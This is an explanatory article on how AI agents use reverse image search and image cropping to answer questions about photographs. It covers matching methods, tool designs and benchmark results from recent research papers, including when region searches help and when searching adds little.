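# Reverse image search and image cropping as tools for AI agents: what they add and how they fail

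## What are reverse image search and cropping, and how does an AI agent use them?

Reverse image search takes a picture as its query and returns matching or similar pictures, along with the web pages they appear on. Since the first such engine for the open web appeared in 2008, people have used it to trace where a photograph came from, find a larger copy, or identify an unfamiliar building or plant. Cropping means cutting a rectangle out of a picture and usually enlarging it.

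AI models can now crop images and run reverse image searches themselves. A multimodal model takes text and images as input, and an agent is a model that works in steps, calling a tool, reading the result, and then either calling another tool or answering. Suppose someone gives an agent a photograph of a busy street and asks when the shop with the small green sign opened. The model may be unable to read the sign, and it may lack information about the shop even after reading the name. Cropping helps it read the sign and searching helps it find out about the shop, so people who build these agents tend to supply the two tools together.

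### How an engine matches one picture to another

Some reverse image search methods look for copies of a picture. The engine computes a short code for every picture in its index, computes another for the query, and compares them. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid nine cells wide and eight high, removes the colour, and records a 1 wherever a cell is brighter than its right-hand neighbour and a 0 otherwise, which gives 64 bits. Resizing a picture or saving it at lower quality changes few of the bits, so two pictures whose codes differ in only a few places are almost certainly the same picture. This method fails on heavily cropped pictures because each cell then covers a different part of the scene. To handle crops, engines instead compute codes for many small, distinctive patches and look for the same patches in the same arrangement. TinEye, an engine that specialises in copies,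 finds resized, cropped and edited versions of a picture and usually leaves out pictures that merely look similar.

The other family looks for resemblance. A neural network called an encoder turns each picture into a vector, which is a list of (typically) several hundred numbers. Training pushes the encoder to give similar vectors to pictures with similar content. The engine then ranks its index by how close each stored vector lies to the query's vector, and the usual measure is cosine similarity:

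similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths. It gives 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if each picture were represented by only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

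Vectors also let an engine combine a picture and text in one search. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), a paper on visual questions that require outside knowledge, uses CLIP, an encoder that places pictures and text in the same vector space. One of its tools encodes the picture and the user's question separately, averages the two vectors, and uses the average to search a knowledge base of captioned images. Commercial engines combine several signals. In 2018, Microsoft's engineers described Bing's system as using encoder vectors alongside features for colour, category, faces and duplicates.

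The two families yield different kinds of evidence. An exact match is a result that shows the same picture, possibly resized or lightly edited, so the page's caption, date and credit are claims about that picture. Those claims can still be false, because people reuse old pictures under new captions. The oldest copy in an index also may not be the first one published.

A visual match looks similar to the original image but may show a different object, place or event. Its caption describes that other image, so it can suggest a name, but the agent has to check the name against details in the original. A high similarity score does not confirm it. A good encoder gives nearly the same vector to two photographs of one stadium taken at different games, which helps in identifying the stadium but is misleading if the question is which game was played. A ranking by similarity also always has a top entry,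 even when the index contains nothing relevant.

### Why a model misses small things

Models can only take in images up to a certain size, so the software around them shrinks larger ones to fit. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels, and small text is the first detail to become unreadable.

Suppose a photograph 4,000 pixels wide contains a sign 80 pixels wide. If the photograph is shrunk to 1,000 pixels wide for the model, it still looks fine as a whole, but the sign is only 20 pixels wide. A ten-letter name across it would have two pixels per letter, too few to read. If the agent instead crops a region 800 pixels wide around the sign and enlarges it to 1,000 pixels, the sign becomes 100 pixels wide, five times as wide as in the shrunken photograph.

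A crop can recover only the detail in the original file. In the example, returning from 20 pixels to 80 restores detail, and the further enlargement to 100 adds none. If a messaging app had already reduced the photograph to 1,000 pixels before the user uploaded it, the crop would only enlarge and blur the same 20 pixels.

In the Google announcement *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, Doshi (2026) writes that models usually view an image in "a single, static glance" and have to guess at any detail they miss. It is unclear how much this still matters for the strongest models, which have improved quickly at nearly everything else. The best recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The models had no tools and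 saw each picture whole. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try.

The models scored lower on consistency. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each variant correctly on all four tries, for sixteen correct answers in total. On the vision families, GPT-6.2 Astra earned credit 90.2% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon 69.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 62.4%. Across all 18 models, visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

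That last figure is the share of failures attributed to poor sight on this particular test, and the share among everyday errors may be different. About 58% of the prompts include an image, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of somewhat older models had got wrong. A language model also assigned the causes, though a second model that repeated the exercise arrived at 72%.

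Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort lifted its consistency score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic families, but by 3.1 on vision families. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-6 Luna on 22 visual benchmarks, where the final increase in reasoning effort multiplied the model's token use by 2.7 and added 0.7 points. Reasoning longer about the same pixels evidently helps little, whereas a crop gives the model new pixels.

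Cropping may not fix most of the errors that *Humanity's First Exam* found, though. The most common cause of wrong answers was misjudging a position, direction or path (31%), followed by miscounting (23%). In 16% of the cases where a model got a prompt wrong, the error involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over. Enlarging a photo of overlapping keys does not uncover the ones at the back. Models also show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), whose 2,876 short questions range from reading text to visual tracking, so the problem is not limited to small print.

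### What the agent sends and what it gets back

To a model, a tool is a name, a short description and a list of arguments. The model writes a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. In the notation of *Neos* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a search agent from Alibaba, the model has a history hₜ at turn t, chooses an action aₜ, and receives an observation oₜ. Appending the pair (aₜ, oₜ) to hₜ gives the next history, hₜ₊₁. The model's weights stay fixed throughout a run, so anything it learns from its tools must be stored in this history, which researchers call a trajectory.

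A typical set of tools looks like this:

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Crop tool | An image index and the coordinates of a box | The chosen region, as a new picture |
| Reverse image search | An image, sometimes with a box | Titles, page addresses and often thumbnails |
| Image search | Words | Pictures and the pages that carry them |
| Text search | Words | Titles, page addresses and snippets |
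| Page visit | A page address, often with a stated goal | The page's text, or a summary of it |

The name "image search" can be confusing because it refers to different tools in different papers. The ImageSearch tool in *Neos* takes a text query, while "image search" in several other systems takes an image and is listed in this table as reverse image search.

*SenseNova-MARS* (Chng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent from the Chinese company SenseTime, gives its tool definitions in full. The crop tool takes four numbers between 0 and 1, which mark the top-left and bottom-right corners of the box, and an image index. Index 1 is the original picture, 2 is the first crop and so on, so the model can crop a crop. Other systems use a scale from 0 to 1,000. Both scales measure position as a fraction of the picture's width or height. In the example above, a crop from pixel 1,600 to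 pixel 2,400 of the original is 0.4 to 0.6 on the first scale. The model can therefore choose a box while looking at a shrunken copy, and the software can cut the same box out of the full-size file, which keeps detail that the shrunken copy has lost.

Designs differ more in their search tools. An agent can search with the full picture (a whole-image search) or with a crop of it (a region search). The reverse search tool in *SenseNova-MARS* takes no arguments, so the model cannot choose a crop as the query. The tool in *NoteVQA* (2026), a test made of real people's questions about pictures, searches with the question's own image and can be used only once. *EviRover* (2026) describes a more flexible tool that accepts an image and an optional box, so the agent can isolate a region and search with it in one call. Zhou and colleagues also make region search possible by giving every picture in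 a run, including crops, its own identifier, which the model can pass to the search tool.

An agent often receives a digest of the search results. The search tool that Zhou and colleagues built sends the picture to Google Lens through Serper, a company that sells programmatic access to Google's results. It collects up to ten matches, each with a title, links and a thumbnail. A small separate model then ranks them by how likely each is to show the same subject as the query, and writes a summary of three to five sentences. Because different pictures can show the same subject, the list can mix exact and visual matches without labelling them. The main agent can still open a thumbnail to check. In *Neos*, searches return text and image addresses, and the agent has to request an image to see it. This saves room in the trajectory, but the agent may never look at the match it relies on.

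An agent might use both tools on the street photograph. It notices a green sign that it cannot read and sends the crop tool a box around the shopfront. The enlarged crop shows a surname and a painted emblem, but many shops share the surname, so the agent sends the crop to reverse image search. Two of the ten results have the same emblem in the thumbnail and the name of a bakery in the title. The agent opens one of those pages, finds the year the bakery opened in a paragraph on its history, compares the page's photograph of the shopfront with the crop, and answers.

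Real runs are often less tidy. Chng and colleagues print one in which the user asks how many years passed between the founding of a company advertised on a red sign in a stadium and the start of the stadium's construction. The model cropped a box a twentieth of the picture's width and a twentieth of its height, and read the name Rakuten. A text search gave 1997 as the founding year. The model then ran a reverse image search on the stadium and answered 19 years, attributing a 2016 construction start to that search. The two results printed with the run name the Japan National Stadium in their titles, but neither mentions construction, and the model never opened a page. The year is correct, but it may well have come from the model's training rather than the search.

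### From TinEye to the chatbots

TinEye opened in May 2008. Google followed in 2011 with Search by Image, which let people find a picture's original source and track where else it had appeared (Kellett, 2026, *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*). Google Lens arrived in 2017 and became part of Google Search the next year. Zee News' *Google Turns 25* describes it as comparing the objects in a picture with other images and ranking those images by similarity and relevance. In 2022 Lens replaced Search by Image as Google's default. This shifted the emphasis from where a picture came from to what is in it, and agents that search through Lens get results with the same emphasis.

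Cropping reached the mainstream chatbots later. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), published that April, introduced o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, zoom and rotate a user's picture while reasoning. With these tools, and without browsing the web, OpenAI's approach scored 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in crowded photographs. OpenAI also reported that the models sometimes made redundant tool calls and could misread a picture even when the tool calls were right. It has since retired both models from ChatGPT. In Google's Agentic Vision, released in January 2026, the model writes Python code to crop or annotate the picture, looks at the result and continues reasoning. Doshi credits this with a gain of 5% to 10% on most vision benchmarks.

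Neither announcement was about reverse image search. Doshi lists it among the tools that Google was still exploring for its Gemini models.

A chatbot that appears to search with a picture may instead be describing the picture in words and searching for those words. Microsoft's *Search by image with AI* (2026) explains that traditional reverse image search matches a picture to similar ones online, whereas Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses a vision-language model to recognise what is in the picture and can then search for that.

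ChatGPT's general web search probably runs on words even when the user uploads an image, though OpenAI's documentation does not settle the question. Kanchwala (2025), in *ChatGPT Introduces Image Search in Web Tool, Enhances Complex Query Handling*, reported that users could now search the web with an uploaded image. But OpenAI's help page, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT typically rewrites a request into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and every example on the page is a string of words. In October 2026 ChatGPT also began to accept photographs of outfits and find similar products, according to Oberoi (2026), in *ChatGPT just borrowed one of Google Shopping's best tricks*. It could do this by comparing vectors against a shop's catalogue or by searching with a good written description of the clothes.

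Only two kinds of product clearly compare pictures with pictures: search engines such as TinEye and Google Lens, and agents that call such an engine directly, like the one from Zhou and colleagues. Google has added Lens to AI Mode, its conversational search, which Kellett says turns one picture into dozens of smaller queries.

For a famous landmark, it hardly matters whether the agent searches with text or with the image, because the model can name the place and search for that name. For an obscure chapel, a description like "small whitewashed chapel with a blue door" fits a great many chapels, while a search with the picture itself might find the parish's own page. Text searches are even less effective for finding the page where a particular photograph first ran. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* points out that a human fact-checker can do this fairly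 quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

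## How much does reverse image search help with questions about rare things?

To answer a question such as "When was this chapel built?", an agent has to identify the chapel and then recall or look up the date. Reverse image search mainly helps with identifying the chapel, after which the agent can use text search and page visits to find the date.

A long-tail question is about something so rare or so recent that a model is unlikely to have learned the answer in training. The term comes from graphs that rank subjects by how often they appear, where a few famous ones form a tall head and the rest form a long tail. Models learn what things look like from captioned pictures and learn facts mostly from text, and a rare subject may have plenty of only one of these. For example, a minor castle can have a long encyclopedia article but only a few captioned photographs online, so a model may be able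 to name its builder but fail to recognise it in a picture.

Some simple algebra shows when searching with the picture should pay off. Let n be the probability that the model names the subject correctly, f the probability that it answers correctly once it has the right name, and g the probability that it answers correctly without the name, by guessing. Then:

accuracy = n × f + (1 − n) × g

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when it can name the subject of an image and 10% when it can't. If reverse image search doubles the share of subjects it can name from 30% to 60%, its accuracy rises from 31% to 52%. In general, accuracy rises by (n′ − n) × (f − g), where n and n′ are the probabilities of naming the subject before and after the search, and f and g are the model's accuracy with and without the name. The gain is largest when the model knows a lot about a subject it can't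 recognise. There is no gain if the model already recognised the subject, or if it knows nothing about the subject even after learning the name. In the second case, it also needs a text search.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Reverse Image Retrieval Cues Parametric Memory in Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Moor and Leskovec (2024) tested reverse image search with models of the GPT-4 generation. Their program sent each picture to Google's reverse image search and gave the model a screenshot of the results along with the original picture and the question. On 1,650 questions from InfoSeek, a collection of factual questions about pictured things, this raised GPT-4o's score from 39.2% to 46.9% and the older GPT-4V's from 31.3% to 44.7%.

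The researchers checked a sample of 99 questions by hand and found that in 99% of cases the screenshots of search results gave context but not the answer. They then replaced the picture with its subject's name, for example by asking the models to imagine an image of Bouzov Castle and say which country it is in. Every model scored far higher. GPT-4o had evidently learned many of these facts but failed to connect them with the picture.

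The words in the results seem to have mattered more than the pictures. In a smaller test on 550 questions, GPT-4o scored 42.5% with no search and 48.0% with a full screenshot of the results. Covering the pictures made no difference, but covering the titles and captions cut the score to 45.8%. This is consistent with the search helping mainly by providing the name of the thing in the image.

The gains from search depended heavily on the subject. GPT-4o's score rose from 35.3% to 59.3% on buildings, stayed at 33.3% on animals, and fell from 54.7% to 47.3% on food. Xu and colleagues also compared the questions where search turned a wrong answer into a right one with those where it did the reverse. The subjects in the first group tended to have fewer Google results, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). This fits the long-tail account, although the number of Google results is only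 a crude measure of how often a subject appeared in a model's training data.

Rarity alone doesn't make a subject easy to find. On 300 photographs of snakes, GPT-4o gave the exact species name 5.3% of the time without the search and 12.3% with it. A new photograph of a snake usually has no copy on the web, so the engine can only return photographs that look similar, and many snakes look alike. In a sample of 50, the search screenshot showed the right genus or common name 17 times. A particular castle is much easier to find because there is only one of it and other visitors have photographed it from the same spot.

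### VC-VQA

These are old models, and newer ones recognise far more. The most detailed recent evidence is VC-VQA, the test that *Beyond Entity Recognition* introduced in November 2026. It has 30,000 questions, 10,000 of each of these types:

- Outside-picture questions ask for something visible only in a different picture of the subject, such as what a person wore at a particular event.
- Lookup questions describe someone or something in the user's picture by appearance and ask for a fact about them.
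- Matching questions state a fact and ask whom or what in the picture it fits. One example asks who was born in the United States, and where that person is in the image.

The researchers tested 21 models, the newest from spring 2026, under four conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model sees only the picture and the question. In the oracle condition, the researchers give it information they know is correct, either the names of the relevant subjects or the exact sentence or image that contains the answer. In the knowledge-base condition, the model gets material from a fixed collection of illustrated Wikipedia pages, which includes lookalike decoys. In the web condition, an agent searches the open web.

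Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best closed-book score, at 57.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 37.5%. When the researchers replaced each picture with a detailed written description, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 14.7%, and the average across all models fell by 32 points. A small model wrote the descriptions, and better ones might have preserved more detail. The large drop is still a bad sign for chatbots that search using a written description of a picture.

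Supplying names raised accuracy by about 39 points on lookup and matching questions, which concern the user's own picture. It raised accuracy by only about 1 point on outside-picture questions, because knowing who someone is does not reveal what they wore on a given day. Supplying the correct evidence added another 18 points overall.

The 39 points somewhat overstate how much a name helps. An answer to a matching question has to include the name, so supplying the names gives away part of the answer. On a version that asked only for the visible detail, Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.4% closed-book, compared with 44.8% when it also had to name the subject. Lookup questions are a fairer test, and on those, supplying the names raised the average score of the 21 models by about 36 points, from 38% to 74%.

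Most of the subjects in VC-VQA are not very rare. Each has an English Wikipedia page, and some of the pictures come from a collection of celebrity photographs. GPT-5.4's score on lookup questions rose from 23.8% to 77.0% when it was given the subjects' names, though part of that gain may be because the model tends to avoid naming people from their faces. VC-VQA is therefore good evidence that naming is the difficult step, but weaker evidence about subjects that hardly appear online.

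The researchers ran the web condition with one model, Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba. It both planned the searches and wrote the answers. They then repeated the run with one tool missing. The table gives accuracy in per cent, alongside the same model's closed-book and oracle scores.

| Condition | Outside-picture | Lookup | Matching | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 53.2 | 41.8 | 44.6 | 46.5 |
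| Web, all five tools | 62.2 | 50.7 | 51.5 | 54.8 |
| Web, no reverse image search | 56.4 | 43.8 | 45.7 | 48.7 |
| Web, no image search | 30.8 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 44.1 |
| Names supplied | 53.8 | 76.5 | 84.6 | 71.6 |
| Correct evidence supplied | 81.6 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 86.7 |

With all its tools, the agent scored 8.3 points above its closed-book score. Without reverse image search, it gained 2.2 points, even though it could still crop the picture, search for text and images, and read web pages. The gains without reverse image search were 2.0 points on lookup questions and 1.1 points on matching questions, and the web scores could be off by up to a point in either direction. An agent that can't identify the subject of a picture gets little from its other tools because it doesn't know what to search for.

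Removing image search, the tool that finds pictures from words, barely changed accuracy on lookup questions. On outside-picture questions, accuracy fell to 30.8%, 22 points lower than with no tools at all. The paper's explanation is that these questions depend on outside pictures, but that doesn't account for the gap, because the model with no tools had no outside pictures either. The agent may have relied on irrelevant text instead of a sensible guess from the user's picture.

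The agent also used its tools differently for each type of question. This table shows each tool's share of all tool calls, again in per cent:

| Question type | Reverse image search | Crop tool | Image search | Text search | Page visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-picture | 12.5 | 6.3 | 32.2 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| Lookup | 21.0 | 26.4 | 1.9 | 29.1 | 21.7 |
| Matching | 8.3 | 16.8 | 14.2 | 33.6 | 27.1 |

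A tool's share of calls is a poor guide to its importance. Reverse image search made up only 8.3% of calls on matching questions, yet removing it lowered the score on those questions by 5.8 points. One successful reverse image search can supply the name that every later search depends on.

Qwen3.6-27B gained much more from being given the names than from using web tools. Averaged over lookup and matching questions, it scored 43.2% closed-book, 51.1% with the full set of web tools, and 80.6% with the names supplied, so the tools closed about a fifth of the gap between the closed-book score and the score with names. Many of these pictures show several people or things, and a whole-image search may match the scene rather than the person in question, which is one reason to search with a crop.

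All of this evidence comes from one model of moderate size. The later discussion of errors that agents make after a successful search covers a four-model ablation on another test, MMSearch-Plus.

### When the search adds little

The algebra above implies that search should help less as models get better at recognising things, and the knowledge-base results partly support this. An agent setup with tools for cropping, image retrieval and text retrieval raised GPT-4o's score from 27.3% to 49.6% and GPT-5.4's from 37.5% to 52.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which started much higher, rose from 57.1% to 61.9%.

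Supplying the subjects' names raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on lookup questions from 60.2% to 88.4%, so there were still many subjects for a search to identify. But the search was weak. The agent's retrieval accuracy on these questions was 37.7%, well below the 60.2% that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly without help. Qwen3.6-27B also planned the searches for every model, so Gemini 3.1 Pro did not choose what to look for. A stronger planner with a better index might have helped it considerably more.

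Sometimes the picture contains a written clue that makes reverse image search unnecessary. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes a run in which the picture was enough to identify the website Fine Art America. The agent skipped reverse image search, looked up the site's canvas prints by name, and checked the materials on the product pages.

An unnecessary search can also make an answer worse, as the food questions from 2024 show. The model may recognise a common dish and then change its answer after seeing pictures of similar dishes. Xu and colleagues therefore asked when an agent should not search.

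Suppose that searching every time would fix p wrong answers and spoil q right ones. An agent that chooses when to search will skip some fraction a of the helpful searches and still run some fraction b of the harmful ones. Compared with always searching, it loses a × p correct answers and saves (1 − b) × q. Choosing is better only if:

(1 − b) × q > a × p

On the InfoSeek questions, searching corrected 221 of GPT-4o's answers but made 94 correct ones wrong. When GPT-4o could decide whether to search, it avoided 31 of the 94 harmful searches but also skipped 38 of the 221 helpful ones, so it scored 46.5%, compared with 46.9% when it always searched. When it was asked to check whether the results were relevant before using them, it scored only 43.2%, because it rejected more than half of the results that would have helped.

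Always searching was the better policy in 2024 mainly because p was more than twice q. A model that recognises more subjects without searching has fewer answers for the search to fix, so p shrinks, and declining to search becomes more attractive even if the model's judgement is no better. But stronger models presumably also judge search results better than GPT-4o did, which reduces q. We don't know which effect is larger for the models of late 2026, and the answer probably depends on the subject of the photograph, such as a sandwich or a chapel.

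### Longer tasks

The questions so far have needed one or two facts, but many practical requests need more. *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 209 tasks based on real photographs and real requests, such as matching a floor in one picture to a product, finding its specifications and working out what it would cost to cover a room. In February 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 27.3% of them. GPT-5.2 completed 24.4%, taking about 14 turns per task.

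Search alone helped one of the two models that Su and colleagues examined more closely. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.2% with no tools and 26.3% with only search and page visits. Adding tools for cropping and other image processing raised its score to 27.3%, a gain of only two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.4% both with no tools and with search alone, and reached 17.7% only with the image tools. Su and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3 Pro could already extract reliable clues from the pictures, which gave it something useful to search for.

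The search setting combined text search with reverse image search, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The researchers also left out tasks that an agent could solve by finding the same picture and question on the web. This makes the test harder and removes the cases where an exact match would be most useful.

The most common cause of failure was misidentifying something in the picture, according to labels that another model assigned. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro misread an unclear logo on the floor of a basketball arena and chose the wrong university, then took generic features such as the roof trusses as confirmation. Such a mistake is especially harmful in a long task because every later search is based on it.

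*BrowseComp-V3* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), released the same month, is another difficult test. Its 300 questions require an agent to combine clues from pictures and text across several publicly searchable web pages. GPT-5.2 answered 6% correctly without tools and 36% with the researchers' own tools, which included cropping and reverse image search. People with PhD-level expertise, using an ordinary browser for up to 30 minutes per question, answered 68% correctly.

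The 6% is low partly because the researchers used strong models to filter out easy questions. The gap between 36% and 68% is more informative. GPT-5.2 completed 58% of the intermediate steps on average, so it often got partway through a question before failing. Perception errors were the most common overall, but the best closed models made fewer of them, and their main obstacle was planning over many steps.

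Newer models have closed much of that gap. *Search-RSI* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 55.0% on BrowseComp-V3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52.1%. *VGR-Searcher* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.0% for its own model, which has only 9 billion parameters and was trained specifically for visual search. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than GPT-5.5 and would probably score higher.

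These scores come from different tools and graders, so small differences between papers mean little. In *ModalSearcher* (2026), for example, GPT-5 scores 13.8% on BrowseComp-V3 without tools, more than twice what Zhang and colleagues found for the newer GPT-5.2. Comparisons within one paper are safer. In *ModalSearcher*, tools raised GPT-5's score from 13.8% to 26.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.5% to 25.3%.

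Reverse image search itself may account for little of that gain. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) points out that on some older tests, a single reverse image search turns a visual question into an ordinary text search. BrowseComp-V3 questions require more looking at images, but Guo and colleagues found that even there, reverse image search made up a small share of the calls by one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An average run had 85.5 calls, including about 36 text searches, 19 page visits and 10 crops, but only 2 searches that used an image as the query.

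## Why crop a picture before searching with it?

A whole-image search works well when the question is about the whole scene. *DeepMMSearch-R1* (Narayan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a boat race in Indonesia and the question of where the race is happening. The boats, the river and the crowd all help the engine find other pictures of the same annual event. But if the user wants to know about a badge on one rower's shirt, the same search will mostly return more pictures of boat races, because the engine doesn't receive the question and nothing directs it to the badge.

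### How a crop changes the query

Consider a picture made up of a badge and a background. As a simplification, assume that the encoder's vector for a picture is the average of the vectors of its parts, weighted by area, and that the badge and the background have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. If the badge fills a share w of the picture, the cosine similarity between the picture and a clean photograph of the badge is:

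similarity = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

When a badge fills 5% of a picture, the picture's similarity to a photograph of the badge is 0.05. Its similarity to another photograph of the same background without the badge is 0.999, so the top results will be photographs of the background. If the agent crops the picture so that the badge fills 80% of it, the similarity to the badge photograph rises to 0.97.

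An encoder represents the whole picture with one vector, and small things contribute little to it. Encoders don't weigh the parts of a picture strictly by area, so a face or a line of large print can count for more than its size. *Beyond Entity Recognition* gives the single-vector problem as a reason for its crop tool, which removes irrelevant background and can supply separate queries for later searches.

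A whole-image search can still succeed if it finds an exact match on a page that discusses the small object. Tao, Teng and colleagues (2025) point out in *MMSearch-Plus* that on easier tests the text around a matching picture often contains the answer. This is less likely with a private snapshot or a frame from an obscure video. Composite pictures are also difficult, because the combination may be new even if each part is widely published. In one run from *SimpleSearch-VL*, the agent searched with only the left half of a composite news image and found matching photographs of the person shown there.

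### How agents choose a region

MMSearch-Plus provides a test for agents and a set of tools for taking it. Tao and colleagues built its 311 tasks from video frames and figures in academic papers, and picked images that Google's image search could not find directly. The questions ask about things outside the frame, such as a person who is facing away or the next goal in a match. The agent therefore must work out which event the picture shows before it can look up the answer.

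To help the agent choose what to crop, people reviewed a set of boxes drawn around details in each picture. The agent sees the original and a copy with numbered outlines, and it can enlarge any numbered region or search with it. Choosing among these regions is easier than finding useful regions in a new photograph, because someone has already judged them worth marking.

DeepMMSearch-R1, an agent from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, has to find the region to crop on its own. The model describes the region in a few words, and a separate detector called Grounding DINO finds and crops the part of the picture that matches. The agent then runs a reverse image search with the crop, and another model summarises the top five results. The agent can also search with the whole picture. A vague description may fit several people or objects, so the detector can crop the wrong one.

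In *Glance-or-Gaze* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model inspects crops before it searches with one. It first decides whether the whole picture is enough. If not, it describes a region, receives several candidate crops, and picks one to search with. In the paper's example, the question is who is celebrating at the centre of a group of footballers. A search with the whole image does not identify him, so the agent describes the region it needs as the face of the person in the centre, receives three candidates, and searches with the first. This search leads to a page about the player's club and its promotion.

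SenseNova-MARS combines cropping, reverse image search and text search, but it uses crops to read details, like the sponsor's sign in the stadium run, not as search images. In their main text, Chng and colleagues describe a search tool that accepts an image index, which would allow region searches, but the published tool definitions omit this option. *VistaHop* (2026), a test of long visual searches, uses the same arrangement.

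This arrangement works for text but is much less useful for objects with no text on them. An agent can enlarge an emblem, but if it doesn't recognise the emblem and can't search with the crop, it has to rely on a description in words.

Repeated cropping can isolate very small details. *SenseSearch* (Chng, Hu and colleagues), the conference version of the same work, shows a run in which the agent is asked the colour of a man's cap. The first crop covers 20% of the picture's width and 30% of its height. The second covers 15% of the first crop's width and 10% of its height, leaving a region 3% as wide and 3% as high as the original, about a thousandth of its area. The agent could then see that the cap was white.

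### A football picture, step by step

*SimpleSearch-VL* gives an example of whole-image and region searches working together. The picture shows England footballers, and the answer depends on a news story about a player's recall to the national squad.

The agent first searched with the whole picture. The results showed only that the picture was related to England football, which was too broad to identify the story. The agent then cropped the goalkeeper and a second player and searched for each separately. The goalkeeper's crop matched Jordan Pickford, which tied the picture to the England squad. From text searches and web pages, the agent then learned that the new manager, Thomas Tuchel, had recalled Jordan Henderson.

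The engine could identify Pickford, and although he wasn't the answer to the question, his name narrowed down what the agent had to look for next. The crop of the second player seems to have mattered less, since the evidence for Henderson came from the web pages. This run was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

### What a region search costs

Cropping a region and then searching with it takes two tool calls. Checking three players this way takes six calls, compared with one for a whole-image search. Agents usually have a limited number of turns, so these calls can use up turns needed for reading web pages.

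Some designs avoid this by combining the steps. The search tool in *SimpleSearch-VL* accepts up to three regions in one call, and the regions can come from different pictures. *HyperEyes* (2026), another search agent, also accepts several regions at once, and its model is instructed to choose regions with a single, clear subject. Combining the steps saves turns, but it may not lower the cost, because the engine still has to run a search for each region.

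*SimpleSearch-VL* reduces the cost further by storing earlier results. When the agent draws a new box, the software compares it with the boxes it has already searched in the same picture, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

If the IoU is at least 0.7, the software returns the stored result. For example, if a box 100 pixels wide and 100 high moves 10 pixels to the right, the old and new boxes share 9,000 pixels out of a combined 11,000, an IoU of 0.82, so the agent gets the old result. Moving the box 20 pixels gives 8,000 out of 12,000, or 0.67, which triggers a new search. Late in training, reusing results brought the extra cost of image searches close to zero. The saving would be much smaller for ordinary users, whose photographs are mostly new to the system.

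The other drawback of cropping is that it removes context. A goalkeeper cropped out of a match photograph could be playing in any match. *PixSearch* (2026) measured how this affects accuracy by restricting which kinds of query a 13-billion-parameter model could use. The model answered 35.9% of questions correctly when it could search only with regions of the image, and 31.9% when it could use other queries but not regions.

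The advantage came mainly from egocentric pictures, which show a scene from the viewpoint of the person wearing or holding the camera and tend to be cluttered. On these, the region-only version scored 32.6%, against 27.5% without regions. On the other pictures, the scores were close, at 44.5% and 43.5%. Removing whole-image queries from the full system lowered its score modestly, particularly on non-egocentric pictures, where the surroundings can help. Most of the benefit from searching came within the first two or three calls, so an agent doesn't need to search every object it can see.

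### How much do regions add?

Three of the projects above compared an agent with and without region tools. This table gives the gain in percentage points from adding them.

| System | Model | Tested on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch-Plus | o3 | Its own 311 tasks | 1.6 |
| MMSearch-Plus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own 311 tasks | 3.9 |
| MMSearch-Plus | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Its own 311 tasks | 1.0 |
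| DeepMMSearch-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average of six tests | 1.8 |
| Glance-or-Gaze | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average of six tests | 1.5 |
| Glance-or-Gaze | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Average of six tests | 1.8 |

The gains are all small, and not all of them come from region search. The MMSearch-Plus experiment added enlarging and region search together. The reduced version in *Glance-or-Gaze* lacked both cropping and the ability to reflect on the chosen crop.

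The MMSearch-Plus results also vary a lot from one question to the next. With the region tools, o3 correctly answered 42 questions it had previously got wrong. Its total rose by only 5, from 112 to 117, so it must have missed about 37 questions it had previously got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 39 and lost about 27. Neither net gain is statistically significant by a simple sign test. Only 1 of o3's 42 new correct answers and 5 of Gemini's 39 involved enlarging a region and then running an image search.

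Region search did not help o3 on hard questions, where it should have helped most. Tao and colleagues labelled a question hard if neither o3 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer it unaided or with whole-image results alone. Adding the region tools lowered o3's score on these questions from 28.1% to 26.9%, so all of its overall improvement came from the easy ones. With only text search, o3 scored 31.3% on the hard questions and 37.0% overall. With the full set of tools, it scored 37.6% overall, only two more correct answers than with text search alone.

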